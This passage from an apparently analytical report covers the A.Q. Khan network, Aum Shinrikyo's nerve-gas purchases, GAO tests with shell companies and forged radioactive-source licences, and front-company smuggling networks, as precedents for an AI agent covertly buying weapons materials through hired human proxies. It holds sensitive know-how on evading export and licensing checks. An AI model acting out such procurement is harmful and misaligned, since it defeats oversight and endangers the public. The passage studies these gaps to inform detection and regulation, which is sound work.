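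George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that the agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but that when the Americans mentioned this figure, the Libyans said they thought it was $200 million. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, repeats the story. If the Libyans were right, the CIA had underestimated the price by half despite years of watching the network. SCOPE's $3.4 million would be less than 4 per cent of either sum, for about 15 per cent of the parts. The comparison is rough, because the price also covered machines, materials and designs, but it suggests that the intermediaries kept much of the money.

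### Informants and the decision to wait

American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s and saw signs during the 1990s that he was selling. British intelligence had similar clues but did not see a pattern in them until early 2000. That April the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, linked Khan to the supply of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it knew that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts. By March 2002 it had established that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. In July it judged his network central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

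Informants seem to have made much of this possible. A Swiss magistrate, Andreas Müller, reported that Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco had worked for the CIA from at least 2000, according to The Express Tribune, another Pakistani newspaper. If he was right, the consultant who withheld information from SCOPE's staff was an American informant throughout his time there. This would help explain how the agencies could follow particular crates from a factory whose managers didn't know what was in them. British intelligence also identified banks and shipping companies that the network used. Intelligence agencies could penetrate an AI agent's network of human proxies in the same way, provided some of the proxies knew enough to be worth recruiting.

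The agencies waited because they wanted to learn the full extent of the network, and the British also hoped to find out about the nuclear programmes of Khan's other customers. Washington had political difficulties too. Pakistan usually denied Khan's activities when American officials raised them, and the Americans were unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change its mind. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan and ran the plant that made its bomb material. By January 2003 the British were worried about how much progress Libya might make, and the British and American governments acted later that year.

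While the agencies waited, between April 2000 and October 2003, Libya received its two P2 samples, all the uranium gas the network ever supplied, the machine workshop and the weapon documents. The delivery of the documents is the hardest to excuse, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. But it is unclear which deliveries the agencies knew about in advance, so it would be unfair to say they let all of them through.

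Critics think the wait was much too long. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again* calls it remarkable that the United States tracked Khan for more than two decades and made little attempt to break up his network. Simon & Schuster says a book by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz exposes a CIA effort to hide the extent of the damage, though a publisher's summary is weak evidence for so serious an accusation. The complaint about delay is stronger for the 1990s than for the years after 2000. Stopping Khan in 1995 might have prevented the Libyan order. By 2002 the agencies were watching a much larger operation and had good reason to locate all of it before acting.

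### The stop at Taranto

On 4 October 2003, the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account that RUSI cites, the authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five, which held thousands of centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. An ordinary customs inspection would probably have missed the parts, since even Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify them from photographs. The officers at Taranto knew which containers to take because intelligence agencies had followed the parts from the factory.

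The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) records in a footnote that the authorities who seized the ship missed another container of P2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya told the inspectors about the container. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) said it came from Malaysia, while Albright and Hinderstein write that the ship carried many Turkish parts that nobody intercepted. Tahir told the police that he sent Libya some Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure.

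The Malaysian police, whose country was taking much of the blame, found it suspicious that the Turkish goods got through. Albright and Hinderstein's simpler explanation is that even good intelligence has gaps. An informant in the Malaysian factory would presumably know much more about its crates than about those from a workshop in Turkey.

### Libya's disclosure and Khan's confession

The American and British governments kept the seizure quiet at first and used it in talks with Libya. Libyan officials could tell from the containers how much the two governments knew, but not who had told them. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) describes the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, as "caught red-handed", but Libya had been seeking better relations with the West since the late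 1990s. The seizure probably sped up a decision Gaddafi was already considering and made it harder for him to admit to only part of the programme.

Libya could now provide evidence that no informant had, including the equipment itself and details of its payments. But its first account was incomplete. It said its dealings with Khan began in 1995, and admitted to earlier ones only after members of the network contradicted that date to the IAEA in 2007. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* dates the first dealings to about a decade before 1995. The inspectors could correct Libya's account because they had also questioned the intermediaries.

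Separate evidence from Iran pointed to Khan. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes. In September 2003, before the *BBC China* reached Taranto, the IAEA's board asked all countries to help establish where Iran had obtained its equipment. Albright and Hinderstein read the request as a message to Pakistan.

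Pakistan's government still resisted arresting Khan. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled calling President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 to warn him that the Americans would go public within weeks. Khan was soon in custody, and on 4 February he confessed on television. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest, and let the IAEA question him only in writing. Khan later said the government had forced him to deny that it had approved any of the sales.

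In South Africa, Meyer's testimony led to further arrests, including that of Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman long involved in the network. But many investigations started slowly, and Albright and Hinderstein thought members of the network might have destroyed important records in the meantime.

### What the buyers got

Libya had ordered a complete plant but received only part of it. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the P2 parts still in unopened boxes, with no rotating parts among them. Tradefin had tried and failed to make the steel rotors. One of the two sample P2s lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from corrosive uranium gas, and only about 2 of the promised 20 tonnes of gas had arrived. Libya had done slightly better with the older P1s. It ran one successfully by October 2000 and began installing them in groups, but had not completed any group by April 2002, when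 it moved the equipment for security reasons.

Libya had also paid for training, which foreign experts gave on several continents. It covered welding, quality control and computerised machining, among other subjects, but Libya said it included no practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. Libya had run into similar trouble before. In the 1980s it used another intermediary to buy a uranium processing plant from Japan, which came without instructions. A foreign centrifuge expert worked with Libyan technicians until 1992, but they never got a machine to work.

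Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples starting in 1987, about 500 P1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, and drawings of the P2 by about 1996. RUSI reports that North Korea is believed to have received around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. The network had recurring quality problems, and Khan had to replace some of the goods he had sold.

### Whether the help sped up the programmes

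Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed nuclear programmes down. The plans Khan took from Europe were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, such as their reasons for preferring one material to another. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one and had to change its other enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a specialist in centrifuge programmes, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown ones. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties, and Khan himself said both countries lacked the infrastructure and trained people to cope with them.

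Montgomery also argues that buying from the network exposed its customers. Their centrifuges all used the same parts, so governments learned which goods to watch for, and discovering the supplier revealed something about every customer's plans. He adds that knowledge of the design helped saboteurs, including whoever wrote Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's enrichment programme. He calls the overall result "a nonproliferation success".

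Albright and Hinderstein came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2005. They thought the network had done "enormous damage" and that Iran would probably not have been able to enrich uranium with centrifuges without it. In their view, even drawings and a few components let Iran skip many difficult research steps, and Libya could have completed its plant in another four or five years. In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a Carnegie Council talk, Gordon Corera, a British journalist who wrote a book on Khan, said Khan had "lowered the barriers of entry". Later events added evidence for this view. By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium, according to RUSI. In 2010 an American scientist visiting North Korea saw a plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running.

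It is hard to tell from Kemp's comparison how much of the four-year difference came from Khan's plans. Countries that design their own centrifuges may have better engineers and factories to begin with. Montgomery himself says that weak industry pushed Pakistan into buying abroad, and that weakness could also explain the delay. We don't know how long Pakistan would have taken with the simpler design.

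Libya fits Montgomery's account best, since two decades of purchases left it without a working plant. But it gave up only a year after the P2 parts began to arrive in quantity, so nobody knows what would have happened if the rotors had come. The IAEA judged that Libya could not make weapon components. That makes a quick bomb unlikely, but it does not rule out a working plant assembled with constant outside help.

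Khan's share of the credit for Iran's centrifuge programme shrinks over time, because Iran also bought a great deal through its own networks. He still deserves some credit for the later models, which came out of a programme that had started with his drawings. Sixteen years passed between the first sale and the inspectors' first look at Iran's centrifuges, which suggests that Khan's help saved Iran little time, and Iran did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

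The argument about exposure is also only partly convincing for Iran. The shared design helped inspectors identify who had supplied the centrifuges, but an opposition group had already revealed the plant. In Libya, the agencies relied heavily on informants and could then follow the parts. Common parts seem to have been more useful for tracing the network than for discovering its customers.

North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery, who accepts that it did well. It chose the better P2 design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. The dimensions of the aluminium tubes it ordered revealed its centrifuge work, but Montgomery thinks intelligence agencies mishandled that clue. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward, though they later helped North Korea build a larger stockpile. A buyer with enough skilled people could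 evidently fill in what Khan's drawings left out.

The designs may also outlast the network. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, including material on weapon design, and that some of the documents members held were more up to date than a related one found in Iran. Files are harder to recover than centrifuges because investigators can't be sure they have every copy. Although a file doesn't supply the skill to use it, the possibility of surviving copies is a good reason to hesitate before calling the outcome a success.

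Albright and Hinderstein also worried that Khan's associates might have helped Al Qaeda, partly because Khan had visited Afghanistan. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official who wrote the IISS dossier, later said investigators had found no link between the two, Dawn reported. Khan's known customers were all governments, and even Libya, with its oil money and state institutes, could make little use of what it bought.

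## 1990 to 2022: buyers with no state behind them

Pakistan and Iraq bought through their embassies, and Libya could keep its purchases on territory that foreign police could not search. An AI agent would have no diplomats or territory. The police and regulators who watch its suppliers could also search its premises and question its helpers, so the closest precedents are buyers without a government. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made chemical weapons in the early 1990s, largely from goods bought in Japan. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has published three tests in which its investigators tried to buy radioactive material for companies they had made up.

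### A rich group with its own companies

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984, and in 1989 the city government registered it as a religious corporation. Members gave it their savings and worked for little or nothing in its computer shops and restaurants. By 1995 it claimed about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. That year, staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated the group and repeated estimates that it was worth about $1 billion, but the receivers in its bankruptcy recovered only a small part of that.

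Some members of Aum Shinrikyo had degrees in chemistry, medicine or engineering, and Asahara put them to work on weapons. Others ran the companies that did the buying. The group put up large buildings near Mount Fuji, took over a struggling machinery firm, bought a sheep station in Australia and imported a helicopter from Russia. Its companies ordered chemicals and equipment from ordinary Japanese dealers. Because these goods stayed in Japan, nobody needed an export licence, and no licensing officer saw the orders. The dealers could see that young companies with few visible customers were placing large orders, which was odd, but chemical companies normally buy chemicals, so the dealers had little reason to call the police.

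Aum's proxies were unusually loyal. Many lived in its compounds, believed in its leader and knew at least part of what their work was for. An AI agent that hired strangers would not have that loyalty, so it could probably get away with less than Aum did.

### Six years of warnings

In November 1989 members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the parents of Aum members, along with his wife and baby son. The family had disappeared from their flat in Yokohama, where someone had dropped an Aum badge, but the police did not find the bodies until September 1995.

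In the summer of 1993, neighbours of an Aum building in eastern Tokyo complained repeatedly of a foul smell. Local officials asked to go inside, but the group refused. The officials took samples from outside and did not pursue the matter further. The group had been trying to spread a disease from the roof, which became known years later. That September, Australian customs officers found dangerous chemicals in the luggage of Aum members arriving in Perth, and a court fined two of them.

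In June 1994 Aum released nerve gas at night in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against the group. The attack killed eight people, including a woman who died in 2008. Suspicion fell on her husband, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had raised the alarm. The following month, people living near Aum's main compound, in a different prefecture, complained of fumes. Police took soil from the area, and by November a government laboratory had found a residue in it that linked the area to the Matsumoto attack. Detectives had also traced sales of the relevant chemicals to companies connected with Aum, using dealers' records that nobody had asked for before the attack.

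Nobody connected these signs partly because Japan's police forces worked by prefecture. Kanagawa's force was responsible for the missing lawyer, Nagano's for the gas attack and Yamanashi's for the compound. The National Police Agency coordinated the forces but did not run investigations itself. Officers were also wary of raiding a registered religion in a country where the pre-war state had persecuted several. Japan had no specific law against making nerve gas until shortly after the subway attack.

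A visit to the compound also failed to expose the chemical plant. After the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the soil finding on 1 January 1995, the group disguised the plant as a place of worship. It then showed the building to Hiromi Shimada, who publicly accepted that it was one. Shimada was a scholar of religion, not a chemist, and the group controlled what he saw.

The police finally planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. Asahara's followers expected it, and on 20 March they released nerve gas on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020, and thousands went to hospital. In 1996 Japan changed its police law to let prefectural forces pursue organised crime outside their own prefectures.

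### What Aum got for its money

Aum had hoped to kill far more people. Its biological programme caused no known casualties. Its chemical programme cost around $30 million by outside estimates, but the plant never reached its intended output and leaks injured some workers. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, draws on interviews with former senior members and stresses how much the work depended on tacit knowledge, which Libya had also found hard to buy.

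This is limited comfort, because a slow and clumsy buyer can still do great harm if nobody acts on the complaints. The group worked for about five years, made repeated mistakes in front of neighbours and officials, and still had time to carry out the attacks.

### The 2007 test: a licence by post

Aum's case shows what went wrong, but hardly anyone tried to stop the purchases, so it doesn't show what would have worked. GAO, by contrast, tested specific checks on buyers of radioactive sources, which builders, hospitals and oil companies use in gauges and other equipment. Terrorists could use the same material in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

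The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some American states. The others, called agreement states, issue their own licences under arrangements with the NRC. There are now 40 agreement states, with about 20,000 licensees (NRC, 2026). An international scale ranks radioactive sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. All three tests centred on category 3 sources, which could cause permanent injury after several hours of close contact but are unlikely to kill.

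For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 they posted nearly identical licence applications, one to the NRC and one to an agreement state. An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections, and the licence arrived by post about four weeks after the application. The investigators never had to leave their Washington office except to collect and send mail, though they needed training in radiation safety. Two suppliers then accepted an altered copy of the licence and agreed to ship machines containing a category 3 quantity of radioactive material in total, but GAO did not buy them.

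The state examiner also telephoned, but she said she would inspect the company's office and storage before granting a licence. GAO had neither, so it withdrew its application. That state had long required examiners to visit new applicants and interview their managers.

NRC guidance at the time listed a visit as one of 12 possible checks, along with searching for the company online and asking the state whether it was registered. An examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip all 12. This was a poor arrangement, since the checks were the most likely way to make an examiner suspicious. GAO thought even a web search or a few calls to local offices would have raised serious doubts.

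The NRC suspended this kind of licensing after GAO briefed it in June. By July it had promised to visit every new applicant for such a licence or require them to come in and prove their good faith. But NRC (2007) also disputed the danger, comparing the radiation from a bomb made with these devices to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

### The 2016 test: three visits, two refusals

In 2015 GAO tested the visits by applying for licences in the names of three more invented companies, one through an NRC regional office and two through agreement states. This time its investigators rented premises for each company but, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), did not try to make them look like working businesses.

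Officials visited all three sites. At two, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, they found the safety facilities inadequate, asked for information missing from the applications and did not grant a licence. At the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and handed them a licence at the end of the visit. The state's own review later found that this official had not followed all of its procedures. Duncan White, a senior health physicist at the NRC, wrote that the two offices that refused had completed every step.

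The visits were therefore decisive only when the official examined the premises closely. All three officials used essentially the same guidance and saw premises that GAO had not fitted out. Two treated this as evidence about the applicant, while the third relied on the applicant's word. Shimada's tour of the Aum compound had failed in a similar way, although the group had put much more effort into preparing the site.

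GAO used its one licence and an altered copy to obtain offers from two suppliers for a total of twice the permitted amount, enough to reach category 2. It again bought nothing. The state revoked the licence and warned suppliers. The NRC told the agreement states to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith. Licensing staff across the country had completed new training by December 2015.

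### The 2022 test: forged licences

The next test bypassed the licensing offices. Beginning in 2020, GAO investigators set up five shell companies in four agreement states, gave them websites, and used forged licences to order from suppliers. They rented no premises, because no regulator would visit. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two suppliers sold them category 3 quantities of radioactive material. GAO paid the invoices and refused the parcels on delivery, so the material went back to the sellers.

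A third order failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* mentions this in a single clause and does not explain who noticed or how, although it is the only known case in the three tests of an order from a supplier failing because of a false licence. GAO put further details of its methods in a restricted version of its report.

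Direct verification, in which the supplier asks the regulator whether the customer's licence is real and covers the order, would have caught these purchases. A visit could not have caught them, since nobody had applied for a licence. The United States already has an electronic system for direct verification, but its rules do not specifically require suppliers to confirm category 3 licences with a regulator.

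The NRC reminded licensees of their existing duties and said it was speeding up a rule change. But it said the findings "do not warrant an emergency change in the rules" and that immediate requirements could disrupt safe medical and industrial uses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*.

The two agencies disagree about what counts as danger. The NRC ranks sources mainly by how badly they could injure someone nearby, and by that measure category 3 sources are a modest risk. GAO also counts the cost of evacuating and cleaning up a contaminated area, which it thinks could reach billions of dollars. GAO has the better case, since the main purpose of a dirty bomb would be to cause fear and disruption. The NRC's worry about disrupting hospitals is a fair objection to imposing a rule overnight, but a much weaker reason for still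 having no rule years later.

### What regulators had fixed by 2026

The NRC has mostly fixed the weakness in licensing visits, at least on paper. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require regulators to visit every unknown applicant for a radioactive materials licence in person and ask about security. GAO had asked the NRC to consider such reviews and now counts that recommendation as implemented. No published test has measured how well officials carry out the visits under the new guidance.

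NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required direct verification for category 3, but in March 2024 the commissioners split two to two. They were "unable to reach a decision", so the proposal was not approved (NRC, 2024). By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on it. The agency has also been working on licences that are harder to forge. According to GAO, it had planned to finish testing new security features by the end of September 2025, but put the work off in favour of upgrading its verification system and now expects to finish in early 2027.

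GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, reports that the agency had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. GAO has also suggested that Congress consider ordering the NRC to update its security measures for category 3. GAO found that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO made to it between 2012 and 2024 on reducing the risk of a dirty bomb, whereas the other agencies involved had implemented almost all of theirs.

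In May 2026 the NRC published a draft rule that would ease licensing for some lower-risk uses. Users of certain gauges, laboratory instruments and medical materials could register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the requirements, instead of applying for an individual licence. The NRC argues that these licences are almost identical. The full package of changes would save regulators and industry about $3 million. Larger quantities that need extra security would stay under the current system.

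Under the proposal, registered users would not receive a visit before starting work. The draft *Guidance for the Implementation of 10 CFR Part 31 Subpart C*, by Bolger, Hammond and colleagues, describes an office review instead, with an early inspection possible if staff cannot establish who the registrant is. For these uses, the proposal would give up some of the protection that the 2007 and 2016 tests supported. It would also add a check by suppliers, who would generally have to verify that the customer holds a registration form validated by the NRC. How much protection this check adds depends on whether suppliers confirm the form with the regulator or only look at a copy.

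An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. But the NRC projected a date of 31 March 2027, according to *NRC Proposed Rule Eases Regulatory Burden on Radiopharmaceutical Licensees*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods.

### How much three small tests can prove

A single success proves that a gap exists. In 2007 the NRC gave a genuine licence to a company with no office, and in 2022 two suppliers sent radioactive material to companies that had no licence.

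The tests provide very little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Officials made only three visits, and one failed to expose the applicant. The visits were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true failure rate could lie anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. The two refusals came from visits to bare premises, so they show that a careful inspector can catch an obvious case. Each test also led to new guidance, training or warnings, so its results describe a system that has since changed.

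GAO's investigators were not typical buyers either. They did not risk prison, so they could be bolder than criminals, and they stopped as soon as they had made their point. Nobody knows whether a later inspection, a suspicious neighbour or a bank would have exposed them if they had kept the material. They also did not have to do anything with it, which was the step Aum struggled with most.

These cases are useful for thinking about AI agents mainly because they show how much of the work needed a person. In 2007 people had to do little more than collect the post and take the safety training, but in 2015 they also had to rent the premises and show officials round. If an inspector visited, an AI principal would need a human proxy to meet them, and a proxy who had been told little would struggle to explain what the business did or how it would store the material.

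Direct verification can expose a forged licence without anyone having to judge the customer, because the regulator's records contain no matching entry. But verification would not have stopped GAO from using the genuine licences it obtained in 2007 and 2015 within their limits, because the regulator would have confirmed them. Only a better examination of the applicant could have prevented that.

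## 2004 to 2026: new rules after Khan, and networks found through trade and bank records

The checks that GAO tested exist because American law requires a licence to own radioactive sources. Khan's network did much of its work in countries with no comparable law for centrifuge parts. To try to close that gap, the UN Security Council has since ordered every country to pass suitable laws, a group of governments has agreed to search suspicious cargo, and an international standard-setting body has told banks to watch for payments that fund weapons programmes.

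### What the new rules ask, and of whom

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan confessed on television. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member, including countries that never signed a relevant treaty. Governments must prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and prohibit anyone from assisting or financing them. They must track and guard sensitive materials. They must also control exports, brokers, end users and goods passing through their ports, and punish people who break the rules. These duties apply to companies only through their own countries' laws.

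The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers Khan's businessmen and, if he sold without permission, Khan himself. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent is an "entity", a question nobody had reason to consider in 2004. The answer may matter less than it seems, since the people who bought and carried goods for the agent would certainly count as individuals.

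By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their laws and 157 had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council. These numbers don't measure how well countries control exports. Albright and colleagues note that many countries still had no general export controls in 2019, fifteen years after the resolution required them.

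The Council's committee on the resolution has few people to help those countries catch up. In March only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wanted the committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wanted it to direct them strictly. The committee must finish a full review by December 2027. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reported in June that work had begun on updating the tables that record each country's laws. The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*.

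The Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop weapons-related cargo, began shortly before the scandal. President Bush announced it on 31 May 2003, four months before the *BBC China* stopped at Taranto. It has no secretariat and created no new legal powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. Governments promise to use the powers they already have.

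Under the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018), those promises include searching ships in a country's own waters, inspecting cargo at ports where it changes vessels, and making suspect aircraft land or refusing them passage. A government also promises to search ships that fly its own flag, but only to "seriously consider" letting another country board them.

The Proliferation Security Initiative has grown from 11 member countries to 116, according to its *APER Joint Statement* (2025), issued after an exercise in Tokyo in December 2025. Most of the members' promises apply only to cargo under reasonable suspicion, so they are of little use until an informant, a supplier or an analyst has identified a particular shipment. The joint statement also lists among the newer problems cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", such as those made by email, which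 a coastguard can't stop by boarding a ship.

The duty on banks came much later, in October 2020, from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Proliferation finance broadly means raising, moving or providing money for weapons of mass destruction, but the duty is narrower. According to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), banks, cryptocurrency firms and certain other businesses must assess the risk that someone will use them to evade the UN's proliferation sanctions, and take precautions in proportion to that risk.

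A bank could meet much of this duty by comparing its customers' names with a sanctions list. That would do little against a buyer with no history, such as an AI agent or a person it had hired last week. The older duty to report suspicious transactions is more promising, because it depends on what the customer does.

Many countries have barely put the sanctions rules into practice. FATF (2025) found that only 16 per cent of the countries it had assessed were highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. The figure was 45 per cent among its own 38 members and 10 per cent among the other 156 countries. A network that can choose where to open an account therefore has many weakly supervised options.

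### Four networks that outlived or met the rules

In 2023, American prosecutors charged Baoxia Liu, a Chinese national, and three associates over alleged purchases of American goods for Iran. Cheng (2024) summarises the indictment for the Institute for Science and International Security in *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies*. From May 2007 until at least July 2020, the group allegedly used four Chinese front companies to buy from 15 American suppliers. The goods went to two Iranian companies with ties to the defence ministry and the Revolutionary Guard.

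The front companies presented themselves as dealers in electronics, thermal imaging and similar products, and the suppliers believed the goods would stay in China. Some of the items were specialised, such as digital compasses and a filament-winding machine, but others were resistors, toggle switches and dowel pins, which few salesmen would find alarming. The customers were more suspicious than the goods, because two of the front companies shared an Iranian director who also chaired the board of Rayan Roshd Afzar, one of the Iranian buyers. A supplier that obtained the list of directors would have had good reason to ask questions.

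The United States put Rayan Roshd Afzar and one of the front companies on its sanctions list in 2017, but the alleged buying continued for another three years. All four defendants were still fugitives in August 2024. The case probably didn't end the trade either. The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the department sanctioned a network in Iran, Hong Kong and China connected to Shiraz Electronics Industries, the other Iranian buyer in the Liu case.

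An insider can give a front company knowledge and contacts. In December 2024 prosecutors in Massachusetts charged an American-Iranian dual national who worked for American microelectronics companies and the head of an Iranian company that made navigation systems for military drones. According to the US Treasury, the two set up a Swiss company, which contracted with American manufacturers for semiconductors and navigation components. The employee allegedly used his position to help. A drone carrying the Iranian company's navigation system killed three American service members in January 2024.

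As far as the manufacturers knew, their customer was a Swiss technology firm. The employee's colleagues were perhaps better placed to notice something, as Khan's colleagues at FDO had been, but the published summary doesn't say whether any of them did. Police arrested both men in December 2024, the American in Massachusetts and the Iranian in Italy. Italy released the Iranian a month later, and he went home.

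*Sidestepping Sanctions*, by the American research group the Wisconsin Project, uses shipping data, company registers and website registration records to describe a network that buys for Pakistan's nuclear programme, without needing an informant or a court file. Pegasus, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had been sending large quantities of dual-use goods to NESTACC, a company in Islamabad, since at least 2014. In March 2020 the US Commerce Department put both on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The department said Pegasus had falsified documents to hide the end user and had given false answers during an end-use check, in which officials try to establish where goods have gone.

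Two months later a new trading company, Odyssey, received its business licence in the UAE, and by September it was shipping goods to Pakistan. The Commerce Department listed Odyssey in February 2022, and a third company, Taantu, was incorporated the next month. By then NESTACC also had a successor, Genesis. Taantu sent Genesis more than 40 shipments in the second half of 2022 and, as far as the trade data show, had no other customer.

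People from the earlier companies were also behind the new ones. Pegasus's manager held shares in Odyssey, and NESTACC's owner was an executive at Genesis, which was in the same building. The Wisconsin Project says only that some of the goods may have gone to restricted nuclear and missile bodies. Genesis and Taantu were still not on the Entity List in June 2023.

Officials in the UAE stopped a much smaller purchase before the goods left the country. The goods were inverters, which Britain had allowed to be exported to Pakistan in 1978. In 2021 a company in a UAE free zone applied for three permits to export inverters worth about $25,000, according to a case the UAE supplied to FATF. The country's nuclear regulator noticed that two of the documents gave different sellers and countries of origin. Investigators found that the supposed seller traded mainly in nuts. They visited the applicant's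 premises and concluded that the company was a front for a buyer abroad. Customs seized the shipment, and the authorities froze three bank accounts holding about $9,500.

| Network | Duration | Companies | Shipments | What sellers or officials were led to believe | First warning | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, supplying Iran | May 2007 to at least July 2020 (alleged) | 4 fronts, 15 US suppliers | Not stated | The goods would stay in China | Not stated | None by August 2024 |
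| Insider and Swiss front, supplying Iran | Start not stated; charges in December 2024 | 1 front | Not stated | The customer was Swiss | Not stated | Both defendants; Italy released the Iranian |
| Pegasus and successors, supplying Pakistan | 2014 to at least December 2022 | 7 | More than 125 by the successors alone | False account of the end user | Not stated; false answers on record by March 2020 | None reported |
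| Inverters through the UAE | 2021 | 1 front, 1 supposed seller | 1, seized | Forged papers about the shipper and the applicant's branches | Conflicting permit documents | None reported |

The inverter case is the only one of the four with a documented first warning, and the only one in which officials stopped the goods. They could stop them because inverters were on the control list, so the buyer had to apply for a permit, and because the regulator's staff compared the papers with each other. None of this would have happened with the dowel pins. We can't conclude from this case that permit checks usually work, because countries choose which successes to send to FATF.

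The gaps in the table are partly deliberate. Prosecutors have little reason to publish what exposed a network if the same clue might expose the next one. Outsiders can therefore see which evidence was enough to bring charges, but often not what started the investigation.

### Searching four million trade records

The Wisconsin Project's researchers started from companies that the government had already named. Finding an unnamed network is harder because its shipments are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones. C4ADS (2021), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, for two years to test a way of finding such networks. They combined machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, with an analysis of who trades with whom.

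The software produced 50 new leads "for further review" from more than four million records. Automating data preparation could also save analysts hundreds of hours, and it helped them identify about twice as many potentially risky companies as earlier manual work had. The project identified at least ten entities that the US government then added to an export control list during the two years. These listings are the best evidence that the method finds real problems. The ten entities and the 50 leads are separate counts, however, so they don't give a success rate of one in five.

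A lead of this kind is a company that deserves a closer look. Its trading partners or goods may resemble those of known smugglers, and an analyst can then check who owns it, what it sells and where its deliveries go. The lead isn't evidence of a crime. Customs records contain what shippers declared, which may be false, and the software can't distinguish a weapons laboratory from a university that buys the same pump.

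Flags have to be checked because, when guilty companies are rare, even a very good tool will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 trading companies are buying for weapons programmes, and that a tool flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would also flag 999 innocent companies, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem. A shortlist of about a thousand companies would still help investigators greatly, but it would be a terrible basis for refusing all those companies' orders.

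C4ADS acknowledges that trade patterns differ between regions and that many countries' data are patchy. In the Liu case, Cheng searched global trade databases for the four front companies and found nothing, perhaps because the databases did not cover all the years or because sanctioned companies carry on under other names. Purchases inside one country leave no customs record, so this method would have missed Aum Shinrikyo's orders from Japanese chemical dealers. A company that makes one purchase and closes would also leave almost no pattern.

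The trial shows that a small team with public data can find companies that a government then decides to restrict, which is useful. But a list of fifty leads does not support C4ADS's suggestion that proliferators may one day find it "impossible" to evade detection.

### What the banks saw

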